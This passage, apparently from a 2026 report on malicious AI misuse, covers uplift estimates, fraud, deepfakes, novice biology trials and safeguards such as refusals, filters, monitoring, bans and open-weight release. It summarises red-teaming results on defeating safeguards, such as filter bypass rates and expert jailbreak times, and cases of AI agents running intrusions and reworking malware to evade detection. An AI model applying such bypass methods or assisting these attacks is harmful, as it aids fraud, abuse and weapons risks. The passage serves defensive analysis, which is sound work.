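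Users also have little reason to act on a warning about harm to somebody else. Disclosure rules have the same weakness, because they rely on people to admit something that may count against them. Curl's form stopped working almost at once, and scientific journals have had a similar problem on a much larger scale. Yongyuan He and Yi Bu found that about 70% of the 5,114 journals they examined had adopted a policy on AI, usually one requiring authors to disclose its use. AI-assisted writing grew just as fast in those journals as in the others. They also checked the full text of some 75,000 papers published since 2023 and found that 76 disclosed any use of AI.

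Caps, deposits and defaults don't depend on judging individual uses or on anyone's honesty. Curl's limit of two open changes applies to everyone, so nobody has to work out who used AI. A company account that stores nothing protects even careless employees, and a tutor that gives hints by default helps a pupil who would have asked for the answer. A warning is still useful when the user didn't foresee the harm and would care about it, for instance when a filter detects a customer's card number and requires confirmation before sending it.

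Limits on volume also affect people who have done nothing wrong. A contributor with three good fixes for curl has to hold one back, and a pupil in Los Angeles who learns well from AI explanations has to do without them at school. Curl could raise the limit for people with a record of sound work, but newcomers would still have to wait.

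## Malicious misuse: what AI below expert level adds

Many people who misuse AI maliciously could do some of the same harm without it. Long before chatbots, fraudsters wrote convincing letters and skilled editors faked photographs. Researchers use "uplift" to mean what AI adds, which is the difference between what a person can do with it and what they could do by other available means.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reports on people who abused the company's models. It treats uplift as the extra harm done with AI compared with no AI, and judges it by speed, scale and depth. This baseline gives a higher estimate than comparing with the best alternative would. If a free open-weight model would have helped a fraudster just as much, a company's chatbot adds little, even though AI as a whole may add a lot.

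### A simple estimate

One can estimate the harm to expect from malicious misuse by dividing the people who might attempt it into groups, multiplying four numbers for each group, and adding up the results:

expected harm = sum over groups of (number of people × chance of trying × chance of success × damage per success)

Suppose there are 1,000 novices and 10 experts, and all of them try. The figures are invented.

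| Group | Successes without AI | Successes with AI | Extra successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 novices | 10 (1%) | 30 (3%) | 20 |
| 10 experts | 5 (50%) | 5.5 (55%) | 0.5 |

AI adds 20 successes among the novices and half a success among the experts, so if every success does the same damage, helping the novices adds 40 times as much harm. But experts may do more damage when they succeed, and if an expert's success does over 40 times the damage of a novice's, helping the experts adds more harm. An expert fraudster might steal ten times as much as a beginner, so for fraud, helping the novices would still add more harm. With weapons that could kill thousands of people, an expert's success could easily do more than 40 times the damage of a novice's.

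The result also depends heavily on what share of each group tries. If only one novice in 100 makes an attempt, but half the experts do, AI adds 0.2 successes among the novices and 0.25 among the experts. AI then adds more harm through the experts, even if their successes are no more damaging than the novices'.

AI can also change how likely novices are to try. Suppose only 100 of the novices would have tried without AI, but all 1,000 try with it. Their successes then rise from one to 30, and a study that measured only the success rate would miss most of the increase. Nobody knows these numbers for most crimes, so the estimate is more useful for finding out which numbers matter than for predicting harm.

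### Volume, cost and missing skills

A mediocre system can increase the number of attempts. Suppose a fraudster can hold 20 conversations a day and one in 100 ends in a payment, which is one victim every five days. With a chatbot, the fraudster can hold 400 conversations a day. Even if the chatbot is clumsier and only one in 200 ends in a payment, that is two victims a day, ten times as many.

AI also lowers the cost of each attempt, which can make a crime worth trying. If a scam earns $500 from one target in 1,000, each attempt is worth 50 cents on average. A fraudster who pays someone a dollar to write each message loses money, but the same scam is profitable if AI writes each message for five cents.

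The third contribution is a skill the user lacks, which can be a common one. Millions of people can write fluent English or retouch a photograph, but a fraudster who couldn't do so once had to hire someone who could, or do without. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes scammers who used ChatGPT to write messages that might be more engaging and "less obviously non-native" than those in traditional scams. A system can do this if it writes as well as the median skilled adult.

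All three contributions help attackers most when a failed attempt does them almost no harm. A fraudster can use a system that gets half its answers wrong, though a hospital can't, because the fraudster can move on to the next target. For someone trying to make a weapon, each failure may use up scarce materials and weeks of work and increase the risk of discovery. A mediocre system should therefore add much more to fraud and harassment than to crimes that require a long series of difficult steps to go right.

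### Misuse in 2023 and early 2024

An early study of reported cases fits this expectation. In *Generative AI Misuse*, Marchal, Xu and colleagues (2024) analysed 191 cases from media reports published between January 2023 and March 2024. In nearly nine out of ten, people used functions the systems were built to perform, such as generating voices or pictures. The rest were attacks on the AI systems themselves, mostly by researchers looking for weaknesses. Only two attacks took place outside research, and one of them involved a tool that artists use to stop AI developers from training on their work.

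The table gives the six most common tactics. A case could involve several tactics or several types of media, so the counts add up to more than the number of cases.

| Tactic | What people did | Count |
|---|---|---|
| Impersonation | acted as a real person, usually with a fake voice or video | 56 |
| Sockpuppeting | invented people and ran accounts in their names | 48 |
| Scaling and amplification | produced or spread material in bulk | 44 |
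| Falsification | made fake evidence, such as pictures of events that never happened | 34 |
| Non-consensual intimate imagery | made sexual images of real adults | 24 |
| Appropriated likeness | altered a real person's picture or other identifying features | 20 |

Most of these cases needed very little technical skill. Marchal and colleagues point out that many of the tactics are much older than generative AI, but that the technology made them cheaper and available to more people. The most common aim was to influence public opinion (27%), followed by making money from products and services (21%) and fraud (18%).

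The study's definition of misuse covers any deliberate use that may cause harm, which is broader than malicious misuse by the two-question test. Some of the money-making cases were content farms, which fill websites and online shops with cheap generated articles and books to earn advertising or sales revenue. Much of the harm they cause is a side effect, so it is incidental. The study relied on news coverage, so it has much the same gaps as the incident databases.

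### What the threat reports of 2026 add

By 2026 there was much more evidence of malicious use. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report*, describe the use of AI for scams, fraud, blackmail and intimate images as well documented, but note that systematic data on the prevalence and severity of these harms remain limited.

AI companies publish case studies of the accounts they ban, and OpenAI's from early 2026 look much like the cases from 2023. Help Net Security's *Fraudsters integrate ChatGPT into global scam campaigns* lists romance scams, fake legal services and influence campaigns, all of which follow long-standing tactics. According to OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026), the people behind such operations typically combine AI with ordinary websites and social media accounts, and may use different models for different parts of the work.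 Banning an AI account may therefore interrupt only part of an operation.

OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) gives an example of AI supplying both volume and missing skills. The people running a group of probably inauthentic accounts invented American and Chinese immigrant personas to encourage an influencer to criticise the United States. They used ChatGPT to write posts, to write code to automate their logins and manage activity on several platforms, and to do clerical work such as formatting data for worksheets.

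Computer intrusion has changed more. Google's threat intelligence group wrote in February 2026 that it had not seen state-backed hackers or propagandists gain any breakthrough ability from AI. In May it reported that criminals had an exploit for a previously unknown software flaw, and that it believed AI had helped develop the exploit. Anthropic concludes in its September report, which covers December 2025 to August 2026, that "sophisticated attacks no longer require sophisticated attackers". The report's cases include a lone political activist, separate groups of criminals and a suspected Russian espionage operator, each of whom sustained a campaign against several victims. Anthropic judges that such campaigns would have required many skilled people a year earlier.

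In most of these operations, AI carried out or coordinated the intrusions, while people chose the targets and reviewed what the system had stolen. In one case, AI agents did nearly all the work of stealing login credentials for more than 40 companies in about 34 hours. The espionage operator used AI to rework its malicious software whenever security products began to detect it. Detection used to slow attackers down and cost them money, but Anthropic thinks capable attackers may now recover faster than defenders can respond.

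These cases weaken the idea that AI below expert level helps only with crude crimes. Only one of them, which involved copying a model's abilities, used Anthropic's strongest models. But those models have stricter safeguards, and the company limits direct access to some of them, so criminals may have been unable to use them. The weaker models are also very good at programming, and an attacker can often tell at once whether code has worked. Models have come closest to experts on this kind of task.

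Anthropic chose the cases because they were notable or new, and says they aren't typical. It can see only the misuse it detects on its own products. The report is good evidence that one person can now run an intrusion that used to need a team, but it can't show how many people do.

### Fraud by impersonation

A fraudster who pretends to be someone else has to contact the victim, win their trust and collect the money. AI helps most with winning trust. Many people treat a familiar voice or face as proof of identity, and imitating either once took acting talent and some luck. In the best-known case, from early 2024, an employee of the engineering company Arup in Hong Kong transferred about $25 million after a video call with colleagues whom fraudsters had faked with AI.

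Official figures suggest that AI is involved in about 4% of reported losses from internet crime. The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center received about a million complaints in 2025, with losses of nearly $21 billion. About 22,000 of the complaints mentioned AI, and these accounted for about $893 million in losses, mostly from investment fraud. The average loss in these complaints was about $40,000, so the loss in the Arup fraud was about 625 times the average.

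The $893 million could understate fraud involving AI, because victims often don't know that AI was involved. It could also overstate uplift, because some of these victims would have believed an ordinary phone call. In those cases AI didn't add to the victim's loss, though it may have lowered the criminal's costs. To measure uplift, investigators would need to know how many of the frauds would have failed without AI, and they can't learn that from complaint forms.

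US consumers reported losing $12.5 billion to fraud in 2024, 25% more than in 2023, according to the Federal Trade Commission. The number of reports barely changed, but the share of people reporting fraud who had lost money rose from 27% to 38%. More convincing scams would produce this pattern, but so would a shift towards investment schemes and payment methods that are hard to reverse. The commission doesn't say how much of the rise is due to AI.

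AI does much less to help fraudsters collect the money. They still need bank accounts or cryptocurrency wallets that investigators can't easily trace, and often people willing to move the funds. Uplift in one part of a crime is worth less when another part limits the total. For example, if a gang can launder only $100,000 a week, more persuasive messages won't let it keep more than that.

### Sexual images made without consent

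A fake sexual image can hurt the person it shows even if nobody believes it is real. Unlike a cloned voice, it doesn't have to be convincing, so a cruder system is good enough. Making one used to require skill in image editing and hours of work, which kept most people from trying. With a specialised app, almost anyone who has a photograph of the victim can make one.

Jiao and colleagues describe a 2023 case at a secondary school in Almendralejo, Spain. Pupils used a commercial app to turn ordinary photographs of female classmates into fake nudes, which then spread through messaging groups. The girls had never used the app, so no warning or age check aimed at them could have protected them.

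In the study by Marchal and colleagues, people made such images of adults slightly more often for money than to harass someone. Everyone depicted in the harassment cases was female. Of those seeking money, some sold fake videos of celebrities, while others charged customers to "undress" a photograph. These businesses add harm that the simple estimate can leave out, because one skilled developer can supply thousands of customers who lack those skills.

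The largest known wave came from Grok, the general-purpose chatbot on the social network X. In late December 2025 and early January 2026, users asked it to alter photographs that other people had posted, often to show women in bikinis or see-through clothes. Grok posted the results publicly, so users didn't need a separate app to make the images or a way to distribute them.

The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, sampled 20,000 of the roughly 4.6 million images that Grok produced on X in 11 days. It estimated that about three million were sexualised and that about 23,000 of those appeared to show children. The New York Times estimated that at least 1.8 million of the 4.4 million images produced over nine days were sexualised images of women.

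Neither figure measures how many images were made without consent, because the group's definition included adults in swimwear and it did not check which images began as photographs of real people. Some users may have altered pictures of themselves or invented a person. Even if only one in ten of the three million images showed a real person who had not consented, that would be 300,000 images in 11 days. The number of victims would be smaller, because some people appeared in many images.

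The technology for such edits had existed for years, so better AI explains little of the increase. The company had given millions of people a free, simple tool, right beside the photographs they might want to alter. In the estimate, this greatly raised the number of people who tried, but had much less effect on the chance that an attempt would succeed. Many users would probably never have looked for an "undressing" app.

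### A laboratory trial with novices

Biological weapons are a much harder test of what AI adds, because reading about a procedure is very different from carrying it out. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of how much AI helps novices carry out biological procedures in a real laboratory. The researchers recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, and randomly assigned them to use either the internet alone or the internet and AI models. The models were the best available from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI in the summer of 2025, without the filters that normally block dangerous biological questions.

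Participants had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks and no guidance from staff. They worked with a harmless virus on five tasks that together stood in for producing a virus from a known genetic sequence. The main measure was how many participants completed the three central tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%), which is not a meaningful difference.

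Other results were more favourable to AI. In a task that involved growing cells, 68.8% of people with AI succeeded, compared with 55.3% of those without, although this difference narrowly missed statistical significance. The group with AI also got further overall, and had a higher completion rate on 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked. Combining the results of all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range ran from 0.74 times, which would mean that AI made success less likely, to 2.62 times.

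The range is wide because so few people finished. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the actual rates, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, so AI may have made a difference even though the trial found no significant one. But a very large effect from those models, such as the threefold rise for novices in the invented example, is unlikely given the results.

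Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because video shows hand movements better than text. The results may have been poor because laboratory work depends on practical know-how that people can learn only by doing the work. If so, better chatbots might not help novices much.

*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) challenges that explanation with a later reanalysis of the participants' conversations and notebooks for one of the tasks. Part of the task was planning, which people could do at a computer. Under the original coding, 56 people with AI got a key part of the planning right, but only 12 of them (21%) then succeeded at the bench. However, many of the 56 had asked for wrong materials as well as the right ones, and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 people began their last attempt with a plan that could have worked.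 If all 12 successes came from those 29, the success rate at the bench was 41%.

Bad advice from the models caused part of the failure. Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer make several of the same mistakes, and the newer models also cope better with badly worded questions. These improvements are a good reason to expect more uplift in a repeat of the trial, but the reanalysis didn't test novices in a laboratory with the newer models, and people with a correct plan still failed more often than not.

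Tests on a computer already show much larger effects. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found that novices with access to AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet. They also did better than experts working without AI on three of the four question sets that both groups answered. However, the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question, and the study had 57 participants, far fewer than the laboratory trial. The models alone often did better than the novices using them, so people with more practice at using AI might gain more.

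The laboratory trial is fairly good evidence that mid-2025 models didn't turn beginners into competent laboratory workers within two months, but it is weak evidence about late-2026 models. Hong and colleagues warn against treating it as a worst case. But in some ways the trial was easier than a real attempt, because it supplied the equipment and materials and participants never had to combine the tasks into one continuous project or hide what they were doing.

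### Why developers separate novices from experts

Anthropic uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. In its assessment of Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic describes the lower one, CB-1, as the ability to "meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background" make a known weapon. A model reaches the higher one, CB-2, if it can functionally replace the experts whose scarcity limits the development of new weapons. In September 2026, Anthropic treated Claude Opus 5.5 as having reached CB-1 but not CB-2, because weaknesses still limited its ability to replace those experts.

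The simple estimate helps explain why one threshold isn't enough. Many people have a basic technical background, so a small rise in their chance of success could matter even if very few of them would ever try. Far fewer people could develop a new weapon, but existing vaccines, treatments and detectors might not work against it, so each success could do far more damage. The two groups also need different help. Novices need reliable instructions and explanations of what went wrong, while experts need good judgement about problems nobody has solved.

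A test of how much a model helps beginners can miss the danger of it helping specialists, and vice versa. A model that clearly explains textbook procedures to a beginner may be useless to a specialist, and a beginner might be unable to use an original idea that saves a specialist months.

Developers don't need proof of uplift to add safeguards. According to Bengio and colleagues, several companies added extra safeguards to models they released in 2025 because their tests couldn't rule out meaningful help to novices. That is sensible when trials are as uncertain as the one with 153 novices, given how much damage a single success could do.

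The higher threshold is more controversial because it depends on replacing experts, and AI can help experts a great deal without replacing them. Anthropic judged at release that Claude Fable 5 fell short of CB-2, but less clearly than earlier models had. It also thought that Mythos 5 without safeguards could "significantly uplift" well-resourced attackers. In the invented example, AI that raises ten experts' chance of success from 50% to 55% replaces none of them, but that increase matters most if an expert's success does over 40 times the damage.

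In *Claude Opus 4.8*, the blogger thezvi also objects that Anthropic's revised policy on new weapons is weaker. The earlier wording covered significant help to attackers in general, while the revised wording covers only the replacement of world-class specialists, which is strictly harder for a model to achieve. He also doubts that only a lack of such specialists holds attackers back. Anthropic could reply that almost any capable model gives experts some help, so a threshold based on help alone would do little to distinguish unusually dangerous models. But a company could avoid that problem by setting a minimum amount of help, without requiring full replacement.

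Testing whether a model can replace an expert is also hard. MCNAIR, which reviewed the public evidence for the Mythos 5.1 decision, found that most of it came from exercises in which people tried to get expert-level help from the model. The model fell short on strategic judgement, original ideas and gauging the reliability of its own advice. Few people are qualified to assess these abilities, and a model might do better with a user who is more skilled at using it.

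The biology cases in Anthropic's September threat report involved scientists, not novices, according to Volz's *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*. Volz reports that the company couldn't determine whether their purpose was harmful, because the same research can lead to a vaccine or to a more dangerous pathogen. Fox Business' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to use AI for biological weapons* counts five such case studies and reports that the company banned accounts. If the scientists' work was legitimate, the bans delayed useful research and prevented no attack. If it wasn't, the scientists belonged to the group whose success could do the most damage, and a trial with novices can't show how much the models would have helped them.

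## Safeguards against malicious misuse

Early in 2025, the American non-profit Consumer Reports examined six voice-cloning products. Four relied on users to confirm, by ticking a box or making a similar statement, that they had the right to copy the voice. An honest customer who had misunderstood the rules might stop there, but a fraudster will tick the box. Warnings and disclosure forms are weak against someone who intends harm for the same reason.

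A malicious user whose request a chatbot refuses can reword it, open another account or switch to a different product. Safeguards therefore rarely make malicious misuse impossible, but they can make it slower, more expensive and more likely to end in arrest. That may be enough to ruin a scam that depends on thousands of cheap attempts, but it offers less protection against weapons, because a single successful attack could do enormous damage.

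### Identity checks and staged release

An identity check ties an account to a real person, for example through a payment card, or a passport and a live photograph. This makes it harder for banned users to return and gives investigators a name. Developers can also use identity checks to offer more help to people with a good reason to need it. In February 2026, OpenAI began letting security professionals verify their identity to get fuller help with work such as finding flaws in software, which both defenders and attackers do.

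Verifying a person's identity doesn't reveal what they intend. Anthropic could not have learned from a passport whether the scientists whose accounts it banned were working towards a vaccine or a weapon. For cloned voices, a more useful check is whether the voice's owner agrees. One of the six products that Consumer Reports examined, Descript, asked for a recorded statement of consent.

These checks protect only the services that use them. Michigan Public's *Law enforcement is trying to combat abusive AI* (2026) describes James Strahler, an Ohio man who used dozens of AI platforms and more than 100 models to make over 700 illegal images. If several of those platforms had blocked him, he could still have used many others.

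In a staged release, a developer gives a new model to a small group first and widens access later. In April 2026, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested Anthropic's Mythos Preview and measured one of the largest jumps in hacking ability it had seen. Anthropic initially limited the model to selected organisations so they could repair their software before attackers had anything comparable. This advantage lasts only until a similar model is available without restrictions. The organisations the developer picks also benefit first, while a small hospital with old software may have to wait for its suppliers to fix the flaws.

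### Refusals and filters

Developers train models to refuse harmful requests by rewarding refusals and by training against people's attempts to get around them. But harmless and malicious users can send the same request. Bengio and colleagues give the example of a question about weaknesses in national plans for responding to biological attacks. The answer could help a student, an official or an attacker, and a model given only the question can't tell which of them is asking.

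A filter is a separate program, usually a smaller AI model, that reads what the user types or what the main model produces and blocks dangerous material. Bengio and colleagues call filters very effective at reducing both accidental harm and misuse, but filters need extra computing power and some attacks defeat them.

In 2025, Anthropic published a test of filters meant to block help with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. Of 10,000 automatically generated attempts to get forbidden information, 86% succeeded when the model had only its own refusals to rely on, and 4.4% succeeded with the filters on. Anthropic then invited the public to try an eight-stage challenge, and four of the 339 participants got through every stage. A few determined people can therefore still succeed, though these participants were working for a prize and had nothing to fear from being noticed.

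AISI's tests also measure safeguards by the effort needed to defeat them. In December 2025, the institute compared two models released six months apart. Its experts needed ten minutes to defeat the earlier model's safeguards against biological misuse and more than seven hours to defeat the later model's. The institute still found a way past the safeguards of every system it tested. Seven hours of expert work would put off most people who are curious or angry, but not a well-funded group.

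Filters are much more effective when the service also limits repeated attempts. If a filter stops 99% of malicious attempts and each attempt is independent, a person who tries 100 times has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. If the service closes the account after five attempts, the chance falls to about 5%. But a person who can easily open 20 accounts still gets 100 attempts, so the filter's effectiveness depends partly on identity checks and bans.

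### The problem of rare offenders

Monitoring means looking through conversations or account activity for signs of misuse, often after the event. It can reveal a pattern that no single request shows, such as one account writing affectionate messages to 300 strangers. But it has to pick out a very small number of offenders from a very large number of ordinary users.

Suppose a service has a billion users, of whom 10,000 are offenders, and a monitor catches 90% of the offenders and wrongly flags only 0.1% of everyone else. The monitor produces 9,000 correct flags and about a million false ones, so fewer than one in 100 flagged users is an offender. A second check that removes most of the false flags would help a great deal.

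| Stage | Offenders flagged | Others flagged | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| First monitor | 9,000 | about 1,000,000 | 0.9% |
| Second check that keeps 90% of correct flags and 1% of false ones | 8,100 | about 10,000 | 45% |
| Weaker second check that keeps 90% of correct flags and 10% of false ones | 8,100 | about 100,000 | 7% |

The second check misses 900 offenders, in addition to the 1,000 that the first monitor missed, but it makes human review practical. At ten minutes per case, reviewing every flag from the first monitor would take about 168,000 hours, while reviewing only those that remain after the better second check would take about 3,000.

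The second check needs different evidence from the first to perform that well. If the first monitor flags a novelist for describing a murder, the rest of the conversation, or the fact that the account belongs to a publisher, would be more informative than rereading the passage.

If the monitor wrongly flags 0.1% of messages instead of 0.1% of users, someone who sends 2,000 harmless messages in a year has an 86% chance of being wrongly flagged at least once that year. A company that treated every flag as grounds for suspicion would soon suspect most of its regular customers.

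Even after the better second check, more than half of the flagged people are innocent. Whether that is acceptable depends on how the service responds to a flag. Refusing one request does little damage if the flag is wrong, and the service can reverse a temporary limit on an account. Reporting all 18,100 people to the police would expose about 10,000 innocent users to an investigation, so reporting someone requires much stronger evidence than refusing a request.

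### Bans and reports to the police

OpenAI banned a ChatGPT account in June 2025 over its violent content. The company considered reporting it to the police, but decided the conversations did not show a credible and imminent plan to hurt anyone. In February 2026, the account's owner carried out a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. OpenAI then discovered that the attacker had opened a second account after the ban. The company said that under its revised rules it would have reported the first account to the police.

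The ban did little because it removed only the person's account. The decision not to alert the police is harder to judge fairly in hindsight. A lower threshold for alerting them would have caught this case, but also many people who were writing fiction or venting anger, and nobody outside the company knows how many. The police might also have found too little to act on.

Referrals are simpler when the material itself is illegal. American companies must report apparent child sexual abuse material to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), which passes the reports to the police. Techdirt, a technology news site, notes that police have arrested several people for using Grok to make such material, in some cases because of reports from X.

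The number of reports is a poor measure of their usefulness. NCMEC received more than a million reports linked to AI in 2025, but most came from Amazon, which had found abusive images in data it collected for training AI. Those reports lacked the details about the images' origin that police need to find an offender. A report that names an account and includes the conversation is far more likely to lead to an arrest.

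Victims of an AI agent can see what it does but not who runs it. The company that hosts the underlying model has records of the account but can't see the victim. Chocron and colleagues propose a way to link the agent to the account. An authorised body, such as the police, places distinctive material where the agent will read it, then asks the company to search its records for that material within a short period. The search identifies the account that sent the material to the model.

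Chocron and colleagues' method identified the right session almost every time in tests where the operator wasn't trying to hide, and they report that a version built for hostile operators also worked well. The method depends on the company keeping records and cooperating. If the account is in a false name, the police get only a starting point, but the company can still shut the agent down.

### Models that anyone can download

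All of these measures depend on a company running the model and being able to see who is using it. Someone who downloads an open-weight model can run it on their own machine, with no account to ban and no record for the police to request. They can leave out any filter and retrain the model so that it no longer refuses. The developer can improve the safeguards in its next release, but can't recall the copies people already have. The Decoder quotes AISI as calling this "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse".

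Some open-weight models rarely refuse requests even before anyone removes their safeguards. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports a test by the non-profit SaferAI in which GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, refused none of the tasks involving offensive hacking or biology that has both peaceful and harmful uses.

How much this matters depends partly on how far open-weight models trail closed ones. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) counts the days since a publicly available closed model first matched an open one's score on a general index. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. The gap for Kimi was 64 days when Moonshot published the weights on 4 November, and it grows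 by a day each day until a better open model appears.

In cybersecurity the gap seems to be wider. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts it at six to seven months as of October 2026, based on GLM-5.3. AISI estimated four to seven months for the earlier GLM-5.2, compared with six to ten months for the models it had tested before. The two groups used different tests, so their figures don't show whether the gap has changed since the summer. Both estimates suggest that safeguards on closed models give defenders less than a year of extra time.

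A developer has the most control before it publishes the weights. *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (Baptista, 2026) reports that Moonshot removed data about hacking from the training of K3.1 Pro while keeping general programming skills. On the company's own test of finding and exploiting software flaws, the model scored 81.0%, compared with 90.5% for a similar version without these measures, so it failed twice as often. It still did better than Moonshot's previous model, and the higher failure rate may be only a modest obstacle for an attacker who can keep trying.

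Filtering may work better for biology, where dangerous knowledge is easier to separate from the rest. Bengio and colleagues judge that it is more effective for broad areas of knowledge than for narrow behaviours. In 2025, Kyle O'Brien and colleagues removed material related to biological threats from the training data of several small models. Filtering removed much of the models' knowledge of the subject without making them worse at other tasks, and it was hard to restore that knowledge by retraining. The models could still reason about dangerous information and use it if someone supplied it with the question.

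After an open model is released, the companies that rent out computing power can still limit misuse. Kimi K3.1 Pro has around three trillion parameters (the numbers that make up the model), far too many for an ordinary home computer. Many people therefore use such models through a hosting company, which can filter requests and ban accounts just as a closed developer can. Hosts have less control over older abilities, since Epoch AI found in 2025 that models small enough for consumer hardware match the best models within about a year.

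Governments could forbid developers to publish the most dangerous models, but other users would lose the benefits of open weights. People can run an open-weight model without sending private data to anyone, and no company can change it or switch it off. Moonshot argues that such models help more organisations inspect and secure their own software, including older systems that get little attention. A restriction based on test results for a few severe dangers would preserve more of these benefits than a general ban. It would have to apply in many countries, because a user in Britain can download a model published in China.

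### Stopping the harm outside the model

Banks, laboratory suppliers and software makers can stop some of the harm no matter which AI model the attacker used. At Arup, even a perfect imitation of a colleague might have failed if the employee had called that colleague on a known number before paying.

Delaying a payment gives victims time to make that call. Since October 2024, British banks have been able to hold a payment for up to 72 extra hours if they have reasonable grounds to suspect fraud. It's hard to tell how much this helps. According to the industry group UK Finance, customers lost £257.5 million in the first half of 2025 to scams in which they made the payment themselves, 12% more than a year earlier. The losses might have been higher without the delays, and a bank has no reason to delay a payment that looks normal.

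There is clearer evidence that speed matters after money is stolen. In 2024, an FBI team that asks banks to freeze stolen funds acted on about 3,000 complaints involving $848 million, and the banks froze 66% of it. Most of these frauds had been reported quickly. The team can do much less once the money has been converted to cryptocurrency or sent abroad.

Many companies that make DNA to order compare each order with the sequences of dangerous organisms and check who the customer is. This could stop someone who has received good advice from a chatbot but can't make the DNA. In October 2025, a team led by Microsoft researchers reported in *Science* that AI-designed variants of dangerous proteins could get past the screening software. The team told the software's makers before publishing, and the updated programs caught about 97% of the variants most likely to work.

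The screening doesn't cover every supplier. Members of the main industry consortium, who say they account for about 80% of the world's capacity, screen voluntarily. A US framework from 2024 tied screening to federal research funding but did not require it of every seller. Screening is therefore weakest against someone who looks for a supplier that doesn't screen. Legally requiring all suppliers to screen would help more than slightly improving the software that careful companies already use.

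For computer intrusion, the best defence is to fix flaws before attackers can use them, and AI has shortened the time available. Epoch AI found that the open-weight model GLM-5.3 could turn security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the update. It did so for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. Refusals by closed models would not have prevented this. Software makers can reduce the danger by sending out each update sooner after they publish the fix.

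### Sexual deepfakes and the law

A faster response also limits the harm from fake sexual images, but no response can undo the harm once classmates or colleagues have seen them. Lawmakers have therefore targeted the tools used to make the images as well as the people who publish them.

| Conduct | US federal Take It Down Act | Britain | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publishing a sexual deepfake without consent | crime | crime | member states must make serious cases a crime by June 2027 |
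| Making one without publishing it | not covered | crime in England and Wales since February 2026 | ban on organisations and professionals using AI for this since 2 December 2026 |
| Supplying a "nudifying" tool | not covered | new crime under the Crime and Policing Act 2026 | ban since 2 December 2026, except for systems with adequate safeguards |
| Leaving an image online after a valid complaint | 48-hour limit, with enforcement since 19 May 2026 | 48-hour limit under the 2026 Act | no fixed EU-wide limit |

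The American law dates from May 2025. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *United States Seizes Domain Names Publishing Nude Digital Forgeries of Famous Women*, publishing a deepfake of an identifiable adult without their consent is a crime if the content is not a matter of public concern and the publisher intended or caused harm.

Strahler pleaded guilty in April 2026, becoming the first person convicted under the Act. 404 Media's *First ‘Take It Down Act’ Sentencing Puts Man Behind Bars* reports that he later received 15 years in prison. The sentence also covered cyberstalking and child abuse images, and the Act's maximum for images of adults is two years, so the case shows little about how courts will treat someone who only publishes a deepfake. In New York, prosecutors have charged two men over thousands of images and videos of celebrities, politicians and acquaintances, according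 to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Two Individuals Arrested for Publishing AI Deepfake Pornography*.

In June 2026, US authorities also seized two web addresses of a site that had published hundreds of thousands of sexual deepfakes. Italian police had alerted them to the site, and French police made an arrest in Nice after receiving the American evidence. This was the first such seizure under the Act. It removed at once a collection that victims would have needed a very long time to remove through separate complaints, but it required investigators in three countries.

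The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces the 48-hour rule. It has warned 12 companies offering nudifying tools that they appear to be breaking the law by giving victims no way to request removal. Each violation could cost a company up to $53,088. A company could add a way to request removal and continue to sell its tool, because the Act covers published images, not software. Victims can also complain to the FTC about platforms that ignore their requests, but only after the image has appeared.

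Minnesota has gone further with a state law against nudifying technology. xAI, the company that makes Grok, sued in July 2026 to block the law, arguing that it is unconstitutional. Techdirt's *The Worst Person You Know Just Filed A Good First Amendment Lawsuit* (2026) is unsympathetic to the company but calls the ban very badly drafted. A law aimed at apps that people use only to undress others in images is easier to defend than one that could also cover general image editors with many lawful uses.

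Britain's Crime and Policing Act became law on 29 April 2026. MLex's *Online platforms, AI providers face tighter UK duties* (2026) reports that companies must remove intimate images within 48 hours of a complaint and block re-uploads, which spares victims from having to keep watching for new copies. A new offence covers people who create nudifying tools as well as those who distribute them, according to Clyde & Co's *The Crime and Policing Act 2026*. The government factsheet *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026) describes another offence, which covers AI models optimised to produce child sexual abuse material. This offence can also apply to open-weight models, because it doesn't depend on a company's controls.

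DWF's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026) notes that only some provisions of the British Act took effect on 29 June 2026, and the rest depend on further regulations. Enforcement under older rules has been modest. In November 2025, the regulator Ofcom fined the operator of a nudifying site £50,000 for failing to check visitors' ages. Age checks keep children from seeing the site but don't protect the women in the pictures.

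The EU's ban is only days old, so it has no enforcement record. The European Parliament's *AI Act* page says that companies had until 2 December 2026 to comply. According to the law firm Cooley, providers must guard against foreseeable misuse and also correct misuse that they observe or that people report. A company in Grok's position therefore could not wait for victims to complain about each image. Fines for banned uses of AI can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, which should matter more to a large company than to an anonymous app maker outside Europe.

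### What safeguards cost other users

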